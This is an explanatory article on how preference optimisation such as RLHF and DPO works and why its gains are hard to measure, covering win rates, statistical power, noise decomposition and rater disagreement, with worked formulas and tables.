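# Why gains from preference optimisation are hard to measure, and which metrics detect them

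## How preference optimisation works and how its results are scored

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between responses. A person, or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many such choices shifts the model towards the kind of response that gets picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler, widely used alternative.

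Engineers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then fine-tune it on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons between answers, comes after both stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes its effect as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller improvement in capabilities. For skills that a program can check, such as mathematics, developers now have a separate method that rewards correct answers directly. The gains from preference optimisation therefore show up mostly in open-ended text, which has no answer key to check against.

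### From a preference pair to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and supplies a template with a space for the new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller prefers the polite response, and this choice is recorded as a preference pair consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (w for "wins") and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (l for "loses").

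In the standard recipe, both responses come from the fine-tuned model. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But each comparison provides very little information. Some early projects had labellers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the engineers then kept only the winner. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair can be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

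The next step turns these choices into numbers. Engineers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. That score is the reward. To connect scores with choices they borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for rating competitors from match results. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

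$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula converts between reward and the probability of winning.

| Reward gap | Share of comparisons the better response wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
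| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 88.1% |

When the reward gap is small, the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred exceeds 50% by about a quarter of the gap. A gap of 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so a reward of zero has no special meaning, and adding 10 to every reward would leave the table unchanged.

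Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the recorded choices. It minimises a loss, which for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is 0.69 if the polite reply and the rude one score the same, 0.31 if the polite one scores a point higher, and 1.31 if the rude one scores a point higher.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value. Each labeller adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever response comes out higher, and the difference between the two biases follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, the logistic. Using a Gaussian distribution instead gives a different model, which converts differences in value into preference probabilities slightly differently. The formula also constrains how preferences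 relate to one another. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but real people's preferences may not follow this pattern.

Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have very few comparisons per response to learn from. When they wrote, Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, with each model appearing in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. One comparison isn't enough to rate a response, so the reward model has to infer its score from features it shares with other responses.

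Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model under training now goes by the name of policy, with the symbol $\pi_\theta$: for any prompt it defines a probability for every possible response, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the ones that score well. Left alone, this process would drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. Lambert's examples of optimisation gone off the rails include repeated text and sudden switches of language. So engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which preference training started:

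$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and the policy's own responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples many responses from the policy, computes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model.

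### The direct route

All this machinery is a nuisance to run, since it involves several large models at once and constant sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Mathematicians already knew which policy solves the penalised problem above. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

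Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward. It comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

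$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs. The term $h_\theta(y_w)$ compares the preferred response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, and $h_\theta(y_l)$ does the same for the dispreferred response. Each logarithm times $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward, so the bracket again contains a reward gap passed through $\sigma$. With a larger $\beta$, the policy has to move less from the reference model to produce a given gap.

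In the email example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy and reference model are the same before training, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the polite reply and halves that of the rude one, the implicit reward gap becomes $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69)$, or about 0.14. The logistic function converts this gap into a 53.5% preference for the polite reply, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

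The DPO loss depends on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. This gap can widen while both probabilities fall, if the dispreferred response's falls further. Lambert reports that this tends to happen in practice. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy now writes better answers, and evaluators have to examine the answers themselves.

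### Scoring with an answer key

Classification tests are easy to score. The model labels a film review positive or negative, or picks one of four options in an exam question, and a program checks the answer against a key. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A score of zero means the model got nothing right, and each correct answer raises the score by the same amount.

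Any finite test is still a sample, so accuracy comes with an error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an imaginary infinite supply. The standard error then indicates how far the measured accuracy typically falls from the figure that the infinite supply would give. For answers that are either right or wrong, with measured accuracy $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions,

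$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score. One of Miller's invented models gets 65.5% on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions. Its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%.

Miller adds that a score like this usually means little until it is compared with another model's. The two models can be tested separately, and comparing them only requires subtracting one score from the other. If the other model scores 63.0%, the difference is 125 questions out of 5,000, and anyone can read those questions.

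### Scoring without one

In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, while the other rhymed more loosely and joked about the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is incorrect, as an answer to an exam question might be, and countless others would have done as well. If one is better, its quality can't be observed directly and can only be inferred when somebody compares the two and chooses.

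The usual score for such tasks is the win rate. An evaluator picks a set of prompts and a fixed opponent, the anchor. The policy and the anchor both respond to each prompt, a person or a model judge (a language model standing in for a person) picks the better response, and the win rate is the share of these judgments that go to the policy. Zhang and Ranganath write it as an average over three sources of variation, namely the prompts, the policy's responses and the anchor's responses $y_0$:

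$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{anchor}}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

A policy level with its anchor scores 50%. The distance from there, the win rate minus one half, is the preference margin $\delta$.

The same improvement in a policy can change its win rate by different amounts, depending on the anchor it is compared against. Suppose preference training improves a policy by 0.5 on the reward scale for every prompt. If the policy and the anchor were equal before training, the win rate rises from 50% to 62.2%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. If the anchor was already 3 lower on the reward scale, the win rate rises from 95.3% to 97.1%, a gain of less than 2 percentage points.

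The table's conversion from reward to win rate holds for a single comparison, and applying it to the mean reward of a test set is at best an approximation. If a policy gains 2 reward points on half the prompts and loses 1 on the other half, its mean gain is 0.5, which the table would convert into a win rate of 62.2%. The actual win rate against the old version is 57.5%, because the S-curve flattens out and large reward gains add proportionally less to the win rate.

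In Zhang and Ranganath's setup, the evaluator chooses the prompts and the two models, but the probability that one response beats another comes from the setting in which responses are judged. Giving the raters different instructions can therefore change the win rate even when neither model has changed, and so can replacing the raters, since people disagree about which response is better.

Some of this instability appears even when the same model repeats the same test. The team that trained Olmo 3, an open language model, ran each of its tests three times on 14 models, and Lambert reports the results. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares responses and there is no answer key, it was 1.24. The missing key may not explain the whole difference, because GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that has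 a key, varied even more, at 1.48. The number of questions and their difficulty also matter.

The standard error formula also applies to win rates, with the number of judgments in place of the number of questions. A policy that wins 52.5% of 1,000 judgments has a 95% interval from about 49.4% to 55.6%. That result could reflect a real gain of 0.1 on the reward scale or no gain at all.

One explanation for why evaluations miss small gains is that evaluators collect too few judgments, because a win rate close to 50% takes far more judgments to distinguish from chance than intuition suggests. A rival explanation is that the standard used to judge outputs is unreliable, in which case collecting more judgments would only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

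Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Zhang and Ranganath defend the win rate because, they argue, no other kind of score follows from preference data alone. Another proposal is to plot reward against KL divergence, so that each gain is judged relative to how far the policy moved to achieve it. Some researchers prefer to set the test in advance, using either a fixed set of preference pairs or written criteria that a response meets or fails. Others keep the model judge because it is cheap enough to judge many responses, and correct its scores for known biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

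## The case that small gains need more judgments

On the statistical view, asking people which response they prefer is a sound method, but evaluators collect too few judgments. A policy that wins 52.5% of judgments in the long run is better than its anchor by that standard, and a large enough test would show it. Such a test needs thousands of judgments, and human evaluations of generated text have usually been far smaller. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate such text, reports a median of 100 texts. It adds that the problem gets worse as models improve, because the outputs of good models differ less often or in subtler ways.

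### The price of a small margin

To test whether a policy beats its anchor, an evaluator starts from the null hypothesis that the policy's true win rate is 50%. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the observed win rate is further from 50% than chance would plausibly produce. The threshold depends on the significance level, which is the accepted risk of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, usually 5%.

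A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that researchers in natural language processing had largely ignored power. Small differences are harder to detect than large ones, so every test has a minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80% or 90%.

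The number of judgments follows from these definitions. Suppose an evaluator collects $n$ independent judgments. If the true win rate is close to one half, the observed win rate has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. At the 5% level, the evaluator announces a difference when the observed win rate lies more than $z_1 = 1.96$ standard errors from 50%. Now let the true preference margin be $\delta$. Observed win rates then scatter around $\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta$, and for 90% of them to clear the threshold, the centre of the scatter must lie a further $z_2 = 1.28$ standard errors beyond it. The margin has to span both distances:

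$$\delta = \frac{z_1+z_2}{2\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

For 80% power, $z_2$ drops to 0.84 and the constant to about 2.

| True win rate | Reward gap | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 3,100 | 4,200 |
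| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. By the same formula, the minimum detectable margin of a 100-judgment test is 0.16, so such a test reliably detects only win rates of about 66% or more. Researchers who plan their sample sizes do use this kind of arithmetic. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65% win rate at 90% power would take about 114 observations, close to the 117 in the table.

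A test that is too small also distorts the differences it finds. Card and colleagues imagine a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) have to prefer the same system before the result is significant at the 5% level, so every sample of that size that correctly detects the preference overstates it. If researchers publish only their significant results, many of the gains reported in small studies will shrink when somebody repeats the studies.

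### Why a classifier needs fewer items

The standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the items that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, because the remaining items provide no evidence about which classifier is better.

Score each item +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the net gap $g$, which is the difference in accuracy. The average of their squares is the share of disagreements $d$, so the variance is $d - g^2$, or roughly $d$ when the gap is small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items required that then simplifies to

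$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\, d}{g^2}$$

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of items. The new one alone is right on 7.5% and the old one alone on 2.5%, a net gap of 5 points. At 5% significance and 90% power, the formula gives $10.5 \times 0.10 / 0.05^2$, or about 420 items. The classifiers should disagree on about 42 of those, and the new one should be right on about three quarters of the 42.

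Two chat models have the same net gap if the new one wins 52.5% of judgments and loses 47.5%, with no ties allowed. Every judgment is then a disagreement, so $d$ equals 1 and the number of judgments needed rises to 4,200. The preference formula in the previous subsection is this formula with $d = 1$ and $g = 2\delta$.

The tenfold difference comes from the forced choice. Suppose a preference test used the classifiers' test items, and the rater picked the correct answer when only one of the two was correct and otherwise tossed a coin. The new classifier would win the 7.5% of items that it alone gets right, plus half of the 90% on which the two models do equally well, or 52.5% in total. The evaluator would need 4,200 judgments instead of 420 to compare the same two models, because nine judgments in ten would be coin tosses. Letting the rater declare a tie on those items would bring the requirement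 back to 420.

Even so, a point of accuracy and a point of net preference are different units. A gain of 5 points in accuracy means five more correct answers per hundred questions. A gain of 5 points in net preference might mean slightly better responses to every prompt or much better responses to a few, and its size also depends on the choice of anchor. A training method could plausibly add 5 points of accuracy on one test and 20 points of net preference on another. The comparison between 420 and 4,200 holds for equal net gaps, but it doesn't show how much harder it is to detect an equally valuable improvement.

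### How close real models come

The formula requires many judgments only if the margin is small. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured real margins in human votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and MT-Bench, a curated benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. Lee discarded ties and kept the Arena pairs with at least 200 remaining judgments. The figures in brackets in the table show how many judgments are needed for 90% power.

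| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| 10th percentile of margins | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Median | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin among those pairs | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

Half of the Arena pairs need no more than 26 judgments, so these figures don't support the description in Lee's abstract of small margins as the usual case. The table does support the narrower claim that close comparisons need more judgments than an ordinary budget provides, which Lee puts at 500 or fewer for a typical Arena pair. Close comparisons are also the most likely to matter for preference optimisation, because a developer testing a new training method usually compares two versions of one model, rather than unrelated models as the Arena does.

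The share of near-ties is uncertain because the samples are small. Six pairs out of 34 is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 34%, and three out of 15 with 7% to 45%. The estimates of how many judgments are needed are also too low, because they count only judgments in which somebody picked a winner. Among the closest Arena pairs, the median tie rate was 21%, so collecting 506 decisive judgments would take about 640 votes.

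Lee advises evaluators to run a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and put the margin they observe into the formula. In Lee's worked example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. But a win rate from 50 judgments has a 95% interval of about 14 points either side. The true rate could be 50%, in which case no number of judgments would find a difference, or 65%, in which case 117 would be enough. A pilot this small can rule out little more than a very large margin. Evaluators would have a firmer basis for the number of judgments if they chose in advance the smallest margin worth knowing about.

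#### Do better prompts help?

An evaluator who can't collect more judgments could try to make each one more informative. Lee claims that curated benchmarks do this by producing larger margins than open-ended ones. In the table, however, the margins on MT-Bench, the curated benchmark, are smaller than those on the Arena at all three percentiles, though with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. Lee's 95% interval for the median margin runs from 0.216 to 0.371 on the Arena and from 0.181 to 0.403 on MT-Bench.

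Two other pieces of evidence in the paper support Lee's argument, but both have problems. In the first, which uses random subsamples of 50 judgments, the typical MT-Bench pair was 6.6 standard errors from a tie and the typical Arena pair only 3.9. Lee drew 3,000 subsamples from MT-Bench, or 200 for each of its 15 pairs, and 29,200 from the Arena. At 200 per pair, the Arena subsamples would cover 146 pairs, but the table has only 34, so the comparison seems to involve a different and broader set of models.

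Lee also looked at pairs of models that appear in both sources and found that results varied between prompts about 1.5 times as much on the Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt occurs only once for a given pair, so that variation includes the random noise in a single vote. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so Lee could measure that noise separately. Adding it back to the MT-Bench figure cuts the ratio to about 1.3. Well-chosen prompts may still make a test more sensitive, but these data are a poor reason to plan fewer judgments.

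Another option is to keep the same prompts but collect more of the judgments on the revealing ones. Lee's main theorem limits what this can achieve. In the theorem, the information in one judgment is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta$ and a fair coin, which is about $2\delta^2$. This information adds up across judgments to a total $K$. For any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is, in the worst case, at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-K}$.

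Prompts can be sorted into types, such as coding and poetry, each with a known share of the whole. If an evaluator doesn't allocate judgments in proportion to those shares, some type gets too few, and in the worst case the models differ only on that type. Proportional allocation therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, up to constant factors.

That guarantee is conservative because the proof places the difference in the neglected prompt type after the evaluator has allocated the judgments. With real prompts, the allocation doesn't affect where the difference lies. If the difference is concentrated in a few types, a small first round of judgments can locate them and a second round can focus on them. Lee proves that this sometimes helps. If the margin is the same for every type, the allocation doesn't matter.

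Lee replayed the two-round method on existing votes. It gave no benefit on the Arena, and on MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. The test would report a difference between two identical models 5% of the time, so it detects almost no real differences on MT-Bench with or without the two-round method.

#### Images, code and published gains

Lee repeated the analysis on two other kinds of output. Pick-a-Pic is a collection of human choices between generated images, and 14.2% of its 5,016 comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, 41% of 66 pairs of models had margins that small. Lee estimates that these near-ties typically need about 1,600 judgments for images and 1,364 for code, although the formula gives only about 1,300 and 1,100 for their median margins.

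The shares are unreliable because Lee included any comparison with at least 10 decisive judgments. With 10 judgments, a model whose true win rate is 65% will score between 40% and 60% nearly half the time, and so be counted as a near-tie. A true tie will fall outside that range about a third of the time. The replications make it likely that close contests occur outside chat, but provide little evidence of how common they are.

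Published gains are better evidence of the sizes that matter. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) recovered 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers, all on benchmarks with model judges. The median claimed gain was about 7 points, and 70% of the gains were smaller than Anand's estimate of the smallest gain the benchmarks can detect at their normal size. Even that threshold is lenient, because it requires only that a gap of the observed size be significant, and a true gap exactly at the threshold reaches significance about half the time. Requiring 90% power would raise the threshold by about two thirds.

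### Noise that averaging can remove

More judgments are one way to shrink the error. Another is to find out where the error comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources. Prediction noise arises because a language model gives different answers to the same question when asked again. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions when another set would have been just as good. For models $A$ and $B$ the two add up:

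$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[A-B]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[A-B \mid x]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}[A-B \mid x]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

Miller had already separated prediction noise from data noise. Wang measured both across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that prediction noise was usually larger. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. They can reduce data noise only by adding new questions, although comparing the two models question by question removes the part that the models share, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions.

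HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, illustrates the combined effect of the two remedies. For models that solve about half the problems, Wang calculates how large an observed difference must be to be significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer each | 6% | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 4% | 8 points |
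| Question-by-question comparison, one answer each | 4% | 8 points |
| Question-by-question comparison, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4 points |

Either remedy alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4 with the same set of problems. These thresholds again apply to the observed gap. To be detected 90% of the time, a true difference would have to be about 18 points with the crudest method and 3 to 7 points with the best.

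Wang also reanalysed two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), scoring both on 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The runs' overall scores showed no meaningful difference. Comparing them bug by bug gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. When Wang also averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors. Each average covers five slightly different models, so strictly this compares two stretches of training, but that is usually the comparison someone choosing between training methods needs.

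Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, can shift the balance between the two kinds of noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a low temperature, while the total noise stayed about the same. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, partly because this can convert the noise into a kind that averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

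### From correctness to preference

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open how far the findings extend. Resampling also matters in open-ended text. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in its outputs to running the same model again on the same prompt. The same statistical logic applies to preference tests, but the savings look quite different.

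A head-to-head preference test is already paired, because the rater sees two responses to the same prompt, so pairing cannot reduce the number of judgments further. Losing the pairing increases it. Suppose an evaluator scores the old and new policies separately against a third model that the old policy beats half the time. A reward gain of 0.1 then raises the win rate from 50% to 52.5%, and both figures have error. Detecting the rise takes about 8,400 judgments per policy, or 16,800 in total, compared with 4,200 for a direct comparison of the two policies. Using the same prompts for both policies and comparing the results prompt by prompt makes up part of the difference, as long as both tend to struggle on the same prompts.

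Averaging is less of a bargain. Let $\delta_i$ be the margin on prompt $i$, and suppose the evaluator draws $K$ fresh pairs of responses to each prompt, with one judgment per pair. Miller's sample-size formula, which allows for several answers per question, then gives the number of prompts as

$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{4\delta^2}\left[4\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{1-4\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{K}\right]$$

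The first term in the bracket is data noise and the second is prediction noise, which here includes the rater's own variability. Suppose, for example, that the average margin is 0.025 and the margins on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Judgments per prompt | Prompts needed | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 4 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,200 |

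Averaging several responses per prompt cuts the number of prompts by up to three quarters but more than doubles the number of judgments. This is worthwhile on a programming test, where a program marks the extra answers for almost nothing. When people do the judging, every extra pair of responses needs another paid judgment, and the money is better spent on a new prompt. So Wang's largest savings transfer to preference tests mainly when prompts are scarce or a model judge makes judgments cheap. Even then, no amount of averaging brings the requirement in this example below about 670 prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which drew eight responses per prompt from each of its models, also notes that extra responses don't reduce the variation between prompts, so evaluators still have to compare models prompt by prompt.

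Every budget so far assumes that the errors in different judgments are independent. Lee calculates what happens if all the judgments in a test share a small correlation, as they might if they came from a few raters with the same habits. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 judgments if they are independent and 1,174 if the correlation is 0.0001. If the correlation is 0.001, no number is enough, because the shared error never averages out.

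Lee reports that correlation in the Arena votes is negligible, but the check behind that claim looked for correlation among votes on the same prompt. Over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair had only one vote, so the check could hardly have found any. It also did not examine whether the same people voted many times.

Repeat raters do make a difference elsewhere. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that significant results required a larger budget once the analysis accounted for the same rater judging many items. The best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The statistical explanation does not cover errors that raters share, which fall under the rival explanation that the standard is unreliable.

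### Classification tests are often too small as well

Tests with an answer key are also often too small to detect the gains that people claim on them, which is an objection to blaming the difficulty on preferences. Card and colleagues showed this for GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks. One of them, SST-2, asks whether a film review is positive or negative and has 1,821 test items. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point for the comparison to have 80% power, while the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the figures were 1.6 and 0.63. They predicted adequate power for only 46% of all the improvements in their sample.

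Larger tests have not solved the problem, because the leading models now score closer together. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the exam had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for correlated results among questions on the same subject. On an older leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons also lacked 80% power.

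Shrinking a test to save money makes things worse. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which video frames to show a model before it answers multiple-choice questions. Researchers often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred such questions, but Lin found that 200 questions can reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from a full test of 900, the better method came out worse in 35.8% of draws. (The difference on all 900 questions was itself too small to be significant.)

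New benchmarks still appear at this scale. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, present a 322-item test of sorting customer messages by department and say that it cannot separate top systems less than about 4 points apart. Papers rarely state such limits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

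The objection is right that an answer key doesn't make small gains easy to detect. A gain of half a point is hard to detect whether a test uses an answer key or preference judgments, and the size of the test relative to the gain matters more than the kind of test. But an answer key makes a large test easier to repeat. A developer can run every new checkpoint through all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and pay only for the computing. The same number of preference judgments would reliably detect a win rate of 51.5%, but people would have to supply 12,032 new ones for each checkpoint.

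## The case that human preferences are an unreliable standard

Critics of preference judgments dispute the statistical view's assumption that a policy which wins 52.5% of judgments is the better policy. Raters make careless mistakes, they want different things from a response, and sometimes most of them are misled by the same flaw. Collecting more judgments averages out the careless mistakes but adds expense. It does much less to resolve differences in what raters want, and it makes a conclusion based on a shared mistake look more certain.

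### Disagreement as random error

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites figures showing that people's preferences match 76% of the time for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. Random choice would give 50%. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of chatbot responses agreed almost 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers judged pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Even the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time.

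Agreement rates between human raters depend on how a study treats ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a draw. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time.

The simplest account of disagreement is error. Suppose every pair contains a better response, and each rater picks the wrong one with probability $e$, regardless of which response is better and of what other raters do. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

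$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 2a-1 = (1-2e)^2$$

Now suppose a rater who never errs would give the new policy a win rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta$. Real raters pick the new policy's response when it is better and they are right, and also when it is worse and they are wrong:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta\right)(1-e) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta\right)e \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\delta \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{2a-1}\;\delta$$

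Errors shrink the margin to $\sqrt{2a-1}$ times its error-free size. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so errors multiply that number by $1/(2a-1)$.

| Agreement between raters | Error rate of each rater | Share of the margin that survives | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 80% | 11% | 77% | 1.7× |
| 76% | 14% | 72% | 1.9× |
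| 73% | 16% | 68% | 2.2× |
| 63% | 25% | 51% | 3.8× |
| 56% | 33% | 35% | 8.3× |

When annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, a margin that would be 2.5 points without annotator error shrinks to 1.7, and the number of judgments needed to detect it with 90% power rises from 4,200 to about 9,100.

The 2.2 multiplier applies only when an evaluator starts from the margin that perfect raters would show. The margins that Lee measured in Chatbot Arena came from real votes, as does any win rate observed in a pilot, so they already reflect rater errors. Multiplying by 2.2 in those cases would count the errors twice.

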